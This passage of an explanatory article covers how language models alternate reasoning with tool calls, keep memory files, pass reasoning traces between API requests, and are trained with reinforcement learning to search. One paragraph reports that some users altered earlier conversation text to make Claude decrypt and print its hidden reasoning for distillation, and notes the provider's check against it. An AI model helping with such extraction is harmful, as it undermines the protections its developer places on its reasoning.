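# How AI models use tools while reasoning and keep memory in files

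## What tool calls, reasoning traces and memory files are

A large language model is a program that continues text. Its developer trains it on an enormous amount of writing, adjusting billions of numbers called weights until the model predicts that writing well. The weights then stay fixed. Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and "agents" that do longer jobs such as repairing software, consist of a language model with ordinary software around it. Since about 2025, leading models have been able to pause while working through a problem, have the surrounding software run a web search or open a file, read the result, and continue. The same ability lets them save notes in a file and read them a week later.

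Both abilities make up for gaps in the model itself. A model's knowledge stops where its training data ends. According to Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?*, Claude Fable 5 learned from data up to January 2026 and the older Claude Haiku 4.5 from data up to July 2025, and either may give wrong answers about anything later. Even a new model is already out of date when it is released. Anthropic's specification page for a newer model, *Claude Fable 5.1*, lists a training cutoff in June 2026 and a release date of September 1, 2026. It also lists a retirement date no earlier than September 2027, when the newest facts in the model's weights will be more than a year old.

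The model also keeps nothing from one use to the next. OpenAI tells developers that each request for text is "independent and stateless". A chat looks continuous only because software resends the earlier messages with every new one. When a chatbot greets a returning user by name, its software has stored the name and included it in the model's input.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a woman tells an AI assistant that her cousin is getting married in York at 2 p.m. on Saturday of next week, and that she will travel from London. A week later, she asks in a new conversation, "Which train should I book for the wedding?" The model's weights contain a good deal of information about the railway between London and York, but nothing about her cousin or this Saturday's timetable.

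Her message reaches the model as tokens, the words and parts of words that a language model reads and writes. The software around the model, called the harness, sends the message along with standing instructions and descriptions of the available tools, here a web search and a folder of notes. All of this has to fit in the context window, the maximum number of tokens the model can take into account at once.

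Before it answers, the model works through the problem in text called a reasoning trace. Anthropic calls this "thinking", and many researchers call it "chain of thought". In *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the sample problem is to find the greatest common divisor of 1071 and 462. The trace goes through Euclid's algorithm: 1071 is twice 462 plus 147, 462 is three times 147 plus 21, and 147 is exactly seven times 21, so the answer is 21. For the train question, the model might first write that the message gives neither a place nor a time, and that notes from an earlier conversation could supply them.

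The model then writes a tool call, a structured request for an outside program to do something, in this case to open the notes. The model cannot open a file itself because it only produces text. The harness opens the file and adds its contents to the context as a tool result. (Developers can write this software themselves or use something ready-made, such as Anthropic's "tool runner", which handles the loop of calls and results.) The file contains a line that the model wrote the week before: wedding in York, Saturday, 2 pm, coming from London. This is a memory file, a file outside the context window that a model reads, and often writes, to carry information between sessions. A session is one continuous run or conversation, and a new one starts without the context of the last.

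The model now has a route and a deadline, so it resumes reasoning and calls the search tool for Saturday's trains. Suppose the results mention engineering work that adds an hour to the journey, so the obvious train would arrive at ten past two. The model considers this in its trace, searches again for earlier departures, finds a train that arrives at noon, and recommends it. Developers call this interleaved thinking, which means that reasoning resumes after each tool result instead of happening only once at the start. Without it, the model would not have searched for an earlier train, because nothing in the original question called for one.

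The woman would see little of this. OpenAI tells developers in its guide to reasoning models that they cannot see the reasoning tokens either. Anthropic returns, at most, a different model's summary of the trace.

### Weights, context and outside storage

When the model writes its answer, it can use only what is in its weights or its context window. The notes folder, the railway's website and any other file or database that a tool can reach are outside storage. Their contents can affect the answer only after entering the context window.

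Only further training changes the weights. The woman cannot add her cousin's wedding to them by mentioning it, however often she does.

The context window is easier to fill, and its contents are lost sooner. Anthropic's *Context windows* likens it to a "working memory", separate from the data a model was trained on. Nearly everything in a session counts towards its limit: standing instructions, tool descriptions, messages, tool results, images, documents, reasoning and the answer. The four models that Anthropic now lists first (Claude Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5) each have a window of one million tokens, and some older Claude models have 200,000. OpenAI says reasoning can use anywhere from a few hundred to tens of thousands of tokens for one response, and advises developers new to reasoning models to leave at least 25,000 tokens free for reasoning and output. The results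 of a long search therefore leave less room for reasoning about them.

External storage outlasts the session and can hold far more than any context window, but the model has to fetch what it needs. A tool call copies text from the timetable page or the notes file into the context, and the model then works with that copy. Of the two, the model can write only to the notes file. Writing there doesn't change the model's weights as training does, so without the file, next week's session would start with no record of this one.

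### One search before answering, or several while reasoning

A model with web access may search only once before answering, unlike the model in the train example. In this simpler design, software runs a search and the model answers from the results. An earlier edition of OpenAI's web search guide described this method, in which a model without reasoning passes the user's query to the search tool and responds from the top results, without any planning. The method is fast, and OpenAI recommended it for quick lookups. An older programming interface, Chat Completions, still uses it. According to the current edition of the guide, the model there always retrieves information from the web before it responds.

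This would work badly for "Which train should I book for the wedding?" A search on those words may well return pages about bridal gowns. A better-worded query would still leave out York, because no web page connects it to this woman's plans. With only one round of results, the model also couldn't respond to the engineering work.

In the other design, the model has several tools, including search, and decides as it reasons whether to search, what to search for, and whether the results are good enough to stop. OpenAI's reasoning models can also open a page from the results or look for a phrase within it. Searching this way takes longer. The most extensive version, which OpenAI calls deep research, can run for several minutes and often draws on hundreds of sources.

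A developer who lets the model choose when to search gives up speed and also the guaranteed lookup that automatic retrieval provides. The model may answer from its weights when it should have searched. For example, Anthropic warns that with thinking turned off, Claude Haiku 5.5 can skip a tool call it needs if the developer also asks for output in JSON, a fixed data format.

### From ReAct to the current models

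Alternating reasoning with tool use began as a way of writing prompts. *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) used PaLM-540B, a large Google model, without changing its weights. The prompt contained worked examples, six for one set of questions and three for another, in which a person had written out a thought, an action, the resulting observation, the next thought, and so on to the answer. The model then followed the same pattern on new questions. Its tool was deliberately weak. The model could only fetch the first five sentences of a named Wikipedia article, find the next sentence on the page that contained a given phrase, or finish with an answer.

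The paper also states the idea formally. At step *t*, an agent has a context *c*ₜ, made up of its observations and actions so far, and picks an action from a set *A* of things it can do to the outside world. ReAct enlarges that set to *A* ∪ *L*, where *L* is the space of language. An action from *L*, called a thought, changes nothing outside and brings back no observation, so it only lengthens the context: *c*ₜ₊₁ = (*c*ₜ, thought). This description still fits current systems, in which reasoning and tool calls form one growing sequence of text and only the tool calls get a reply from outside.

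The results were mixed. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that each require facts from at least two Wikipedia passages, the alternating method got 27.4% exactly right, compared with 25.7% for actions alone and 29.4% for reasoning alone, with no lookup. On FEVER, where the task is to judge whether Wikipedia supports a claim, the alternating method scored highest, with 60.9%, compared with 58.9% for actions alone and 56.3% for reasoning alone.

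Yao and colleagues then read 200 of the HotpotQA attempts by hand. Invented facts or reasoning accounted for 56% of the model's failures when it reasoned without lookup, and for none when it alternated reasoning with lookup. However, faulty reasoning accounted for 47% of failures with lookup, compared with 16% without it, and the model often got stuck repeating a step it had already taken. In another 23% of the failures with lookup, the search returned nothing useful. Combining the methods produced the best scores. On HotpotQA, the score rose to 35.1% when the model fell back on its own knowledge after lookup reached no answer. On FEVER, the score rose to 64.6% when the model turned to lookup after repeated attempts from memory disagreed.

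Researchers dispute whether the alternation itself accounts for ReAct's gains. Yao and colleagues had reported their largest gain, 34 percentage points over methods trained for the task, on ALFWorld, a text-based game. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) attributes ReAct's performance on such tasks to the close resemblance between the worked examples in the prompt and the problem to be solved. Changes as small as a synonym in the examples could hurt performance. This is a serious objection to ReAct as a prompting technique, but it applies less to models trained to alternate. The original paper already contained a hint that training mattered more. With smaller versions of PaLM, ReAct prompting did worst of the four methods on HotpotQA, but ReAct did best after the models were trained further on just 3,000 successful examples. With that training,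 the smallest model beat every prompting method used on a model nearly eight times its size.

OpenAI trained o3 and o4-mini, released on April 16, 2025, to decide when to use a tool as well as how. Its launch post (OpenAI, 2025) said it had done this with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks, its attempts are scored, and the behaviour that scored well becomes more likely. In one example, a user asks how California's summer energy use will compare with the previous year's. The model could search for utility data, write a short program to make a forecast, draw a graph and explain it, searching again if the early results fell short. In the system card, a safety document of the same date, OpenAI (2025) stated that the models use tools within their chains of thought, and counted web browsing, file search and memory among those tools. These are a company's descriptions of its own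 product, but they mark the point at which a major developer began training models to choose when to search and selling that ability. OpenAI has since removed both models from ChatGPT.

A month later, in May 2025, Anthropic announced Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. In *Introducing Claude 4*, it presented tool use during extended thinking as a beta feature and claimed a marked improvement in memory when developers give the models access to local files. Opus 4, for instance, kept a "Navigation Guide" for itself while playing Pokémon. Other systems already had memory outside the model, and Anthropic was advertising a model that was better at deciding what to write down. Pan, Huang and Yang (2026), in *Memory as Asset*, which they call an early draft, describe ReAct and its first successors as agents without lasting memory, and list several systems that added it from 2023 on.

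Interleaved thinking, a beta feature in May 2025, had become the default by autumn 2026. Anthropic turns thinking on by default in Claude 5 and later models, and developers cannot turn it off in some of them, including Opus 5.5 and Fable 5.2. Interleaved thinking is automatic in every model that supports "adaptive" thinking, where the model determines how much to reason about each request. Claude Haiku 4.5, a small older model, does not support adaptive thinking. OpenAI also says its reasoning models can think between tool calls. The model it recommends for most such work, GPT-6.2 Astra, rejects any request that sets its reasoning effort to "none".

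## How a model alternates between reasoning and tool calls

When a model calls a tool, it writes the call and stops, which ends the request. Once the harness has the tool result, it sends a new request containing the conversation so far, with the result at the end, and the model continues from that text. Reasoning that reads like one train of thought can therefore span two runs of the model, or dozens.

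Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* illustrates one cycle with the question "What's the weather in Paris?" The developer's first request contains the question and a description of a tool named get_weather, including its one required input, a city. The model responds with a reasoning trace, in which it notes that the user wants the current weather and that it has a function for this, and a tool call, which contains an identifier, the tool's name and the input, "Paris". The developer's program then looks up the weather and sends a second request with three items in order: the original question, the model's response unchanged, and a tool result that has the same identifier and reads "Current temperature: 88°F". The model answers that it is 88°F (31°C) in Paris.

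The harness has to find the call in the model's text, so the format matters. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on a family of models from the Chinese developer DeepSeek, reproduces the instructions those models receive. The model must finish its reasoning before it opens a marked block of one or more calls, each with a tool's name and parameters. It writes text parameters as they are, and numbers, lists and true-or-false values in JSON. DeepSeek introduced this layout, a variety of XML, because it found that XML led to fewer faulty calls. In JSON, every quotation mark inside a piece of text needs a backslash before it, and omitting one can make the whole call unreadable. A model that passes a long program to a tool has many chances to make this mistake.

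### What the model can reconsider after a result

Anthropic's second example needs two tools. A user asks for the total revenue from 150 units sold at $50 each, and how it compares with average monthly revenue. Without interleaved thinking, the model reasons only once, before the first tool call, and plans to multiply 150 by 50 and then check the database. It calls a calculator, which returns 7500, and queries the database, which returns an average of 5200. It then answers that revenue is $7,500, or 44% above the monthly average.

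With interleaved thinking, the model reasons only about the multiplication in its first trace. After the calculator returns $7,500, the model notes the result in a second trace and decides to query the database. After the database returns $5,200, the model calculates in a third trace that $7,500 is 44% more, then writes its answer.

Both versions end with the same correct sentence. Anthropic points out that a model can make one tool call after another with or without interleaving, which changes where the reasoning appears. Without interleaving, the results still enter the context and the model can act on them, but it has to go straight from a result to its next call or its answer. In the first version, it therefore had to get the 44% right while writing the sentence that contains it.

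The difference would matter more if something went wrong. Suppose the database stored revenue in thousands and returned 5.2. The initial plan has no step for that, and a model that goes straight to its answer might report revenue more than a thousand times the average. If it reasoned about the result first, it could compare the two numbers, suspect the units and query the database again. It could also question the comparison, since the 44% means little unless the company sold all 150 units in one month, which the user never said. The model doesn't question this in either of Anthropic's sample traces, so being able to reconsider doesn't guarantee that it will.

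*The MiniMax-M2 Series* (2026), a technical report from another Chinese developer, MiniMax, writes the alternation as a sequence:

τ = (r₁, a₁, o₁, r₂, a₂, o₂, …)

Here r is a stretch of reasoning, a is an action such as a tool call, and o is the observation that comes back. Each stretch of reasoning can draw on everything before it, including the earlier reasoning. MiniMax contrasts this with two other arrangements. In "front-loaded" reasoning, the model does all its reasoning before the first action, as in the first version of the revenue example. In "stateless" reasoning, the model reasons at every step, but the harness removes its earlier reasoning from the context. At the fifth step, the model can see the previous four calls and their results, but not why it made the calls or what it concluded from the results.

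### A test of reasoning between calls: the "think" tool

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, could reason at length before it began its response (Anthropic called this extended thinking) but not after a tool result. Until its models could reason between tool calls, Anthropic worked around this with a tool named "think". The tool didn't look anything up but gave the model a place to write a thought partway through a task, much as a ReAct prompt did.

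The main test was τ-bench, in which a model plays a customer service agent. It talks to a simulated customer, follows a company's written policy, and uses tools to look up and change records. On the airline tasks, the model succeeded on 37.0% of single attempts without the tool or extended thinking, and on 57.0% with the tool and a prompt that gave examples of how to reason about customers' requests. On the retail tasks, where the policy is easier to follow, the tool alone raised the score from 78.3% to 81.2%. The gains persisted under a stricter measure, which counts a task only if the model succeeds on every attempt, for up to five attempts.

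The tool alone does not explain the airline result, because the prompt changed too. Without the examples in the prompt, the tool scored above the baseline but below 57%, about the same as extended thinking. None of Anthropic's four set-ups combined extended thinking with the same examples, so the better score may be due more to good instructions than to when the model reasoned.

On SWE-bench, a test of repairing real software, Anthropic compared 30 samples with the tool to 144 without it. It measured an average improvement of 1.6%, which was modest but statistically significant (*p* < .001). Anthropic found no benefit on tasks that needed only one tool call or imposed few constraints. In most cases, it now recommends extended thinking, which has improved, over the tool.

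### Several calls at once

The "think" tool also brought no improvement when the model made tool calls in parallel (several in the same response), presumably because the model had nothing to reconsider until the results arrived.

In the revenue example, the model could request the database query and the multiplication in parallel, because neither depends on the other. The harness would run them together and return two results, each with the identifier of its call, so the user would wait for one round trip instead of two. MiniMax encourages parallel calls during training with a reward for finishing sooner than a reference time. However, the model has to choose all the parallel calls before it sees any of their results. In the train example, the search for earlier departures had to come second, because the model learned about the engineering work only from the first search.

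In chat products, DeepSeek-V4 models make some decisions about searching before they start to respond. They decide whether a message needs a web search, write the search queries, and judge how authoritative the sources should be. A special marker after the user's message triggers each task, and some tasks run in parallel. According to DeepSeek, developers usually give this work to a separate small model, which has to process the whole conversation again. The main model can reuse the processing it has already done, so the answer starts sooner.

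### How the trace survives the pause

The model can use its earlier reasoning after a tool call only if the next request includes that reasoning. This is why the developer in the Paris example sends back the model's whole response and not just the tool call.

Anthropic requires developers who return a tool result to include the trace that led to the call, complete and unchanged. Developers see at most a summary of the trace, so each piece of it comes with a "signature" that contains the full reasoning in encrypted form. When the next request arrives, Anthropic uses the signature to check that Claude produced the reasoning, then decrypts it and puts it back in the model's context. A developer who rebuilds the message, or who filters out passages that Anthropic has redacted for safety, gets a "400" error, the standard web code for an invalid request.

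Other companies have similar rules, though not all of them encrypt the reasoning trace. DeepSeek returns the trace as readable text in a field called reasoning_content. *Thinking Mode*, part of DeepSeek's developer documentation, says that once a request includes tools, every later request must send that field back in full or fail with a 400 error. Tencent Cloud tells developers to send the same field back with the tool result, and warns that the model performs worse otherwise.

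Much other software follows the format of OpenAI's older interface, Chat Completions, but MiniMax (2025) complained in November 2025 that the interface had no way to pass reasoning back in later requests. MiniMax's own version therefore returns the reasoning in an extra field, which developers can send back. LiteLLM's *'Thinking' / 'Reasoning Content'*, documentation for a library that connects programs to many companies' models, warns that Anthropic's reasoning with tools is not fully compatible with software written for OpenAI's format because the two companies handle reasoning over several turns in fundamentally different ways. Developers therefore can't assume that a harness built for one company's models will pass back another's reasoning.

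Anthropic now also checks the text that comes before a trace. Anthropic's *Preserved thinking* explains that some users were altering earlier parts of a conversation so that Claude would decrypt its reasoning and print it. They could then train another model on the result, a practice called distillation. If the standing instructions, tools or messages before a trace have changed, the request fails. The check applies to every account using Claude Fable 5.2 or Mythos 5.2. For Fable 5.1, Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, it applies only to accounts created on or after August 31, 2026.

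This also affects developers who aren't trying to copy Claude. A harness may shorten old messages to save space, insert a reminder, or add a tool halfway through a task, and each of these changes the text before a trace. Anthropic offers ways to make these changes without triggering the error. A developer can also have the affected traces removed. The request then succeeds, but the model no longer has that reasoning.

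Even an unaltered trace may be lost when a developer switches models. Claude Fable 5.1 can read traces from Opus 5.5 on Anthropic's own service, but Opus 5.5 cannot read traces from Fable 5.1. An application that hands a task from Fable 5.1 to the less advanced Opus 5.5 therefore loses the reasoning so far, without an error message. Traces from four of the newest models, including Sonnet 5.5 and Fable 5.2, can also be read only by the account that produced them and any accounts linked to it. Anthropic says this restriction protects private information in a leaked transcript and makes it harder for distillers to move to a new account after a ban.

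Invalid signatures can cause requests to fail, as they did in a January 23 incident described in Anthropic's *Elevated errors* (2026). Claude is available directly from Anthropic and through the cloud services of Amazon and Google, and Anthropic advised developers not to mix traffic between the three while it worked on a fix.

### When developers discard old traces

Traces take up space in the context window, so each developer needs a rule for when to remove them. The rules differ mainly in what happens when the user writes again. After the model recommends a train, the woman going to York might ask, "And how do I get back on Sunday?" Her message starts a new turn. The previous turn ran from her first question to the model's answer, including all the tool calls in between.

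DeepSeek's R1 model dropped its earlier reasoning as soon as the next message arrived. With tools, that rule would have made the model reason through the whole problem again after each call. DeepSeek-V3.2, released in December 2025, therefore kept its reasoning when tool results arrived and dropped it only when the user sent a new message. It kept the tool calls and their results even then. With this rule, the model would still have the timetable when the woman asked about Sunday, but not its reasons for rejecting the obvious train.

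*DeepSeek-V4* describes that as wasteful in long tasks, because the model had to work out its progress again after each new message. V4 has a context window of one million tokens and keeps all its reasoning across user messages when a conversation involves tools. In conversations without tools, it still drops earlier reasoning when the user writes again, since DeepSeek sees little benefit in keeping it. Anthropic's models have also changed to keep more of their reasoning.

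| Model | While tool results arrive | When the user writes again |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Keeps traces | Drops traces, keeps tool calls and results |
| DeepSeek-V4, with tools | Keeps traces | Keeps traces |
| DeepSeek-V4, ordinary chat | No tool results | Drops traces |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, Haiku 4.5 and earlier | Keeps traces | Drops traces, keeps tool calls and results |
| Claude Opus 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Haiku 5.5 and later | Keeps traces | Keeps traces |

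A rough calculation shows what is at stake. Assume that a task takes ten tool calls and that each call needs 1,000 tokens of new reasoning. If the traces stay in context, the model writes 10,000 tokens of reasoning in all. Now assume that the traces disappear after every call and that the model redoes all its earlier reasoning each time. It writes 1,000 tokens before the first call, 2,000 before the second, and so on up to 10,000 before the tenth:

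1,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 10) = 55,000

For *n* calls, the second total is (*n* + 1)/2 times the first, so the waste grows with the length of the task. These totals are assumed rather than measured, and the second is close to a worst case, because a real model can infer some of its earlier reasoning from the calls and results that remain. Still, Anthropic warns developers that removing traces can make a model write considerably more tokens, which suggests that models redo some of their reasoning.

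Keeping the traces also has drawbacks, because the model has to reread them before each call. In the same example, it reads 1,000 tokens of old reasoning before its second call and 9,000 before its tenth, for a total of 45,000 over the ten calls. Anthropic bills retained reasoning as input, although caching (reusing the processing of text that hasn't changed) lowers the cost. The traces also fill the context window sooner, and developers can choose to clear them. Anthropic says that retaining them never makes the model perform worse, but gives no figures.

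### MiniMax's comparison

A week after releasing M2 in late October 2025, MiniMax reported that many applications were using the model incorrectly by leaving out its earlier reasoning. It also published M2's scores on five benchmarks with and without that reasoning, which show how much worse the model performs when it is missing.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Kept | Dropped | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
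| τ²-Bench | Customer service with tools | 87 | 64 | 23 |
| BrowseComp | Finding obscure facts on the web | 44.0 | 31.4 | 12.6 |
| GAIA | Questions for a general assistant | 75.7 | 67.9 | 7.8 |
| xBench | Tasks for agents | 72.0 | 66.0 | 6.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 69.4 | 67.2 | 2.2 |

The company's 2026 technical report explains how it runs this kind of test. Let *H*ₜ be the conversation up to step *t*, and let ⊕ mean "followed by". Normally, the next step starts from

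*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ⊕ (rₜ, aₜ) ⊕ oₜ

For the comparison, MiniMax strips out the earlier reasoning before each run of the model, which leaves

*H*ₜ₊₁ = *H*ₜ ⊕ aₜ ⊕ oₜ

The model can still reason at each step, and its context still contains every call and result, but the model's earlier reasoning is no longer there.

Keeping the reasoning helped on all five benchmarks, and the gaps of 23 points on customer service and 12.6 points on web search are too large to dismiss. The 2.2-point gap on SWE-bench Verified is much less certain, because it amounts to 11 of the benchmark's 500 problems and MiniMax does not say how many times it ran each test. *The MiniMax-M2 Series* lists software engineering and deep search among the areas where keeping the reasoning helps most, but software repair benefits least in the 2025 figures. The later report gives no scores that would explain the difference.

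MiniMax's figures are good evidence that a harness should not strip reasoning traces during a task, but they have two further limits. MiniMax trained M2 on examples in which earlier reasoning stayed in view, so removing it puts the model in a situation it was not trained for. A model trained to work without old traces might lose less. The test also removes reasoning at every step, including between tool calls, whereas DeepSeek-V3.2 removes it only when the user writes again. The test therefore doesn't show whether traces are worth keeping after the user's next message. DeepSeek supports its rule with an argument about wasted tokens rather than a test.

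### How the cycle breaks

The most common failure in these sources is a harness that loses the reasoning trace. The effects depend on whether the model's developer checks for the missing trace. DeepSeek does, so the fault is obvious. In *Deepseek-v4-pro error report*, a thread on the Cursor code editor's forum, Cursor explained that its software did not yet pass `reasoning_content` back when customers connected DeepSeek V4 through their own accounts. The first tool call usually worked, but the second step failed with a 400 error.

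Discarding M2's reasoning triggered no such warning. The application kept running, but the model did worse. MiniMax's *Aligning to What?* attributes much of the early criticism of M2's performance to people who had accidentally discarded the reasoning, out of habit from using simpler reasoning models. A developer who compared models in a harness that discarded reasoning would have blamed M2 for a fault in the harness.

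A harness can also mislabel tool results. Some, such as Terminus, insert them as user messages. DeepSeek's models may then not treat the conversation as one that involves tools. In ordinary chat, V3.2 and V4 both drop old reasoning when a new user message arrives, so they lose their reasoning after every tool call, which the rule for tools was meant to prevent. DeepSeek recommends running its models without reasoning in such harnesses.

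A model can write a tool call incorrectly. With reasoning turned off, Claude Opus 5 occasionally writes a call as ordinary text, so the harness finds no call to run and the user may see the raw text. MiniMax penalises badly formed calls during reinforcement learning. Some Claude models let developers require a tool call, which might prevent a missing call, but the response then begins with the call and skips the reasoning before it. Opus 5.5 and several other recent models reject this requirement.

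Settings can fail silently too. If a developer turns reasoning on or off between a tool call and its result, Anthropic's service disables reasoning for that request without returning an error. Anthropic's *Extended thinking* describes a similar problem with older models, some of which interleave only if the request includes a special header. Claude Haiku 4.5 does not support interleaving, but the service accepts the header and ignores it. In both cases, the developer sees a normal response and has to look in it for traces of reasoning after the tool result.

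## How models are trained to search while they reason

A ReAct prompt shows a model how to search, but the model does not improve with practice. A developer can instead train the model to imitate good searches, but this requires many complete, high-quality examples. Reinforcement learning, which OpenAI used for o3, needs only questions with known answers, because the model makes its own attempts. In *Search-R1*, Jin, Zeng and colleagues (2025) applied reinforcement learning to small open models and published the code, settings and trained models, so their project is the best place to see how the method works.

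### From a question to a reward

Search-R1 gives the model short instructions: reason whenever new information arrives, search as often as necessary, and answer when nothing more is needed. These set a format but recommend no strategy. For each training question, the software then runs a loop:

1. The model writes one token at a time until it closes a search query, closes an answer or ends its text.
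2. If it has closed a query, the software runs the search and inserts the top three passages. The model continues from there.
3. If it has closed an answer, the attempt is over.
4. If it has done neither, the software inserts "My action is not correct. Let me rethink." and the model tries again.
5. After four rounds the attempt ends, with or without an answer.

For one test question, models had to name the birthplace of the singer behind a perfume called Curious. A model trained without a search engine misidentified the singer as Beyoncé and answered "Houston". The Search-R1 model searched for the perfume, retrieved text linking it to Britney Spears, searched for her birthplace, and found McComb, Mississippi. It ran a third search, on McComb, before giving the answer.

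The reward depends only on that answer. If *a* is the model's answer and *a*\* is the reference answer, then

r(x, y) = 1 if *a* = *a*\*, and 0 otherwise

where x is the question and y is everything in the attempt. This is called exact match. "McComb, Mississippi" earns 1 and "Houston" earns 0. The queries earn nothing in themselves.

Training adjusts the model's weights, θ, to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ ‖ π_ref)

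The first term is the average reward over many questions and attempts. In the second, π_θ is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen reference copy, and KL measures how much the two models differ in the probabilities they assign to text. The penalty discourages the model from changing greatly from the original to earn rewards. Jin and colleagues used a small penalty, with β set to 0.001.

Training has to turn a single score for a whole attempt into a change in the probability of each token. One standard algorithm, GRPO, does this by comparing attempts at the same question. Suppose the model tries a question five times and succeeds twice, with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure. The average reward is 0.4, so each success is 0.6 above average and each failure is 0.4 below. Training makes the tokens in the successful attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all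 five attempts fail, none is better than average, and the model learns nothing from their rewards. Search-R1 normally uses another algorithm, PPO, in which a second model estimates how much reward to expect. In Search-R1's experiments, GRPO learned faster, but its rewards sometimes collapsed late in training, while PPO stayed stable.

### Why retrieved text is left out of the loss

An attempt includes search results, which the model did not write. If training treated every token alike, a correct answer would also make the model more likely to produce the Wikipedia sentences in those results, and a wrong answer would make it less likely to, but neither change would teach it to search well.

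Search-R1 therefore masks the retrieved tokens. Each token gets a 1 if the model wrote it and a 0 if it came from the search engine. In a shortened version of the perfume example, with each word as one token:

| Token | search | Curious | perfume | Curious | by | Britney | Spears | search | Spears | birthplace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source | model | model | model | passage | passage | passage | passage | model | model | model |
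| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The loss, the quantity that training reduces, is then an average over the model's own tokens:

loss = (Σₜ Iₜ · ℓₜ) / (Σₜ Iₜ)

Here Iₜ is the mask and ℓₜ is the contribution of token *t*. Only six of the ten tokens count. The name "Spears" appears twice, with a 0 where the passage supplied it and a 1 where the model chose to search for it. The model still reads the masked passage and can use it. The mask also applies to the KL penalty.

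### What the training achieved

Jin and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models with 3 billion and 7 billion weights (3B and 7B), and later one with 14 billion. The models searched a 2018 copy of Wikipedia. The training questions came from Natural Questions and HotpotQA, and the test questions came from those two collections and five others. The scores below are the share of answers that matched exactly, averaged over all seven collections.

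| Method | 3B | 7B | 14B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answering directly | 0.134 | 0.181 | 0.227 |
| One automatic search, then answering | 0.270 | 0.304 | 0.281 |
| Reinforcement learning without search | 0.229 | 0.276 | 0.357 |
| Search-R1 without masking | 0.262 | 0.343 | not given |
| Search-R1 | 0.303 | 0.431 | 0.479 |

For the 7B model, Search-R1 scored 0.431, compared with 0.304 for one automatic search and 0.343 for the same training without the mask. The model also searched more often as training went on. However, the one-search method used an untrained model, and no comparison used reinforcement learning to train a model that always gets exactly one search. Some of the gain could therefore come from practice at reading passages and giving short answers rather than from deciding when to search again.

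The experiment also leaves much untested. The models are small, they get at most four rounds per question, and the answers are a few words long. The models search a fixed 2018 copy of Wikipedia, which has no advertising and few deliberate falsehoods. Researchers built HotpotQA and several of the other collections from Wikipedia, which therefore usually contains the answer. A model trained this way gets little practice with outdated pages, sources that disagree, or questions that have no answer.

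### DeepSeek's 50,275 search tasks

DeepSeek used the same basic method on a much larger model and with live web search. Its technical report, *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025), lists 50,275 search tasks, about 59% of the tasks used to train the model as an agent. The search interfaces were real, but AI agents based on DeepSeek-V3.2 wrote the questions.

DeepSeek builds each question around an obscure person, place or thing that appears in a large collection of web pages. One agent explores the subject with search tools and turns what it finds into a question and an answer. Several other agents, with different instructions or from different stages of training, then try to answer it. A final agent, which can also search, checks all the answers several times. DeepSeek keeps the question only if the original answer is correct and every other answer is demonstrably wrong.

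This filter removes easy questions and should also remove ambiguous ones, since another valid answer would disqualify the question. But the checker is an AI model reading the same web, so a false page that misled the question writer could mislead the checker too. Questions can also be too hard, because DeepSeek trains with GRPO, which gets no signal from the answer reward when every attempt fails. For a separate set of synthetic tasks, such as planning a trip within a budget, DeepSeek kept only those that its model solved at least once in 100 attempts.

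Before reinforcement learning could work, the model had to produce some usable attempts. DeepSeek had examples of reasoning without tools and of tool use without reasoning, so it wrote instructions for the model to use tools while reasoning. The results were unreliable, but occasionally good enough for training to build on. DeepSeek then trained a specialist model for search, used its output to teach the general model, and trained that model further with reinforcement learning on many kinds of task.

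DeepSeek also used broader rewards than exact match. On agent tasks, it rewarded correct outcomes and consistent language, and penalised length. It added requests from its existing training data where search measurably helped. Since such requests may have no single right answer, it had a model score the responses against written criteria.

### Which design choices matter

*An Empirical Study on Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning-Search Interleaved LLM Agents* (Jin, Yoon and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up to Search-R1, tested some of these choices one at a time. The researchers first added a reward for format. A wrong answer in the correct format earned a small amount (0.2 or 0.4, depending on the model), and a right answer in the wrong format lost the same amount. This helped most with base models, which have had no training in following instructions. With PPO, the 3B base model's average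 score rose from 0.303 to 0.389. Its score on Bamboogle, a set of questions that each require two facts, rose from 0.088 to 0.323. The original 3B model had therefore probably struggled more with the mechanics of searching than with the questions.

The format reward did not help every model, although Jin and colleagues describe the improvement as consistent. The 7B base model gained almost nothing with PPO (0.431 to 0.434), and the 7B version that already followed instructions got slightly worse (0.385 to 0.370).

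Jin and colleagues then tried rewarding good searches directly. This is a process reward, which scores an intermediate step, whereas an outcome reward scores the final answer. The model received an extra 0.1 if its answer was wrong but a retrieved passage contained the right one. The 3B model's average score fell from 0.389 to 0.340 with PPO and barely changed with GRPO. They conclude that the outcome reward already teaches the model to write good queries, because good queries lead to right answers. The result may have more to do with this particular reward, which the model received only when it retrieved the right answer and failed to use it.

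A model already specialised in reasoning was a worse starting point than a general-purpose one. A 7B model trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1 reached 0.344 with PPO, compared with 0.434 for the general-purpose Qwen model. With GRPO, the reasoning model's training collapsed. It had trouble writing search calls in the required format, so its searches rarely led to a reward. Larger models did better, up to 32 billion weights, but each increase in size helped less.

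The search engine affected both the models' scores and how often they learned to search. When Jin and colleagues replaced the results with random passages, the model soon stopped searching and averaged 0.241. With BM25, an older method that matches words, it averaged 0.352 and searched more and more often to make up for poor results. With the best engine, which matches meaning, it averaged 0.430 with a moderate number of searches.

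A model could also use a different search engine after training. The model trained with the best Wikipedia search engine correctly answered 26.5% of a sample from SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions, when it used that engine and 60.3% when it used Google. On Bamboogle, switching to Google raised its score from 42.4% to 56.0%. Training on a fixed corpus therefore carries over to the live web, at least for short factual questions.

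### Right answers with poor support

An exact-match reward is the same for a lucky guess as for a careful search. *Search-G1* (2026) points out that a right answer does not show that the model used its search results, because it may have searched needlessly and then recalled the answer from its weights.

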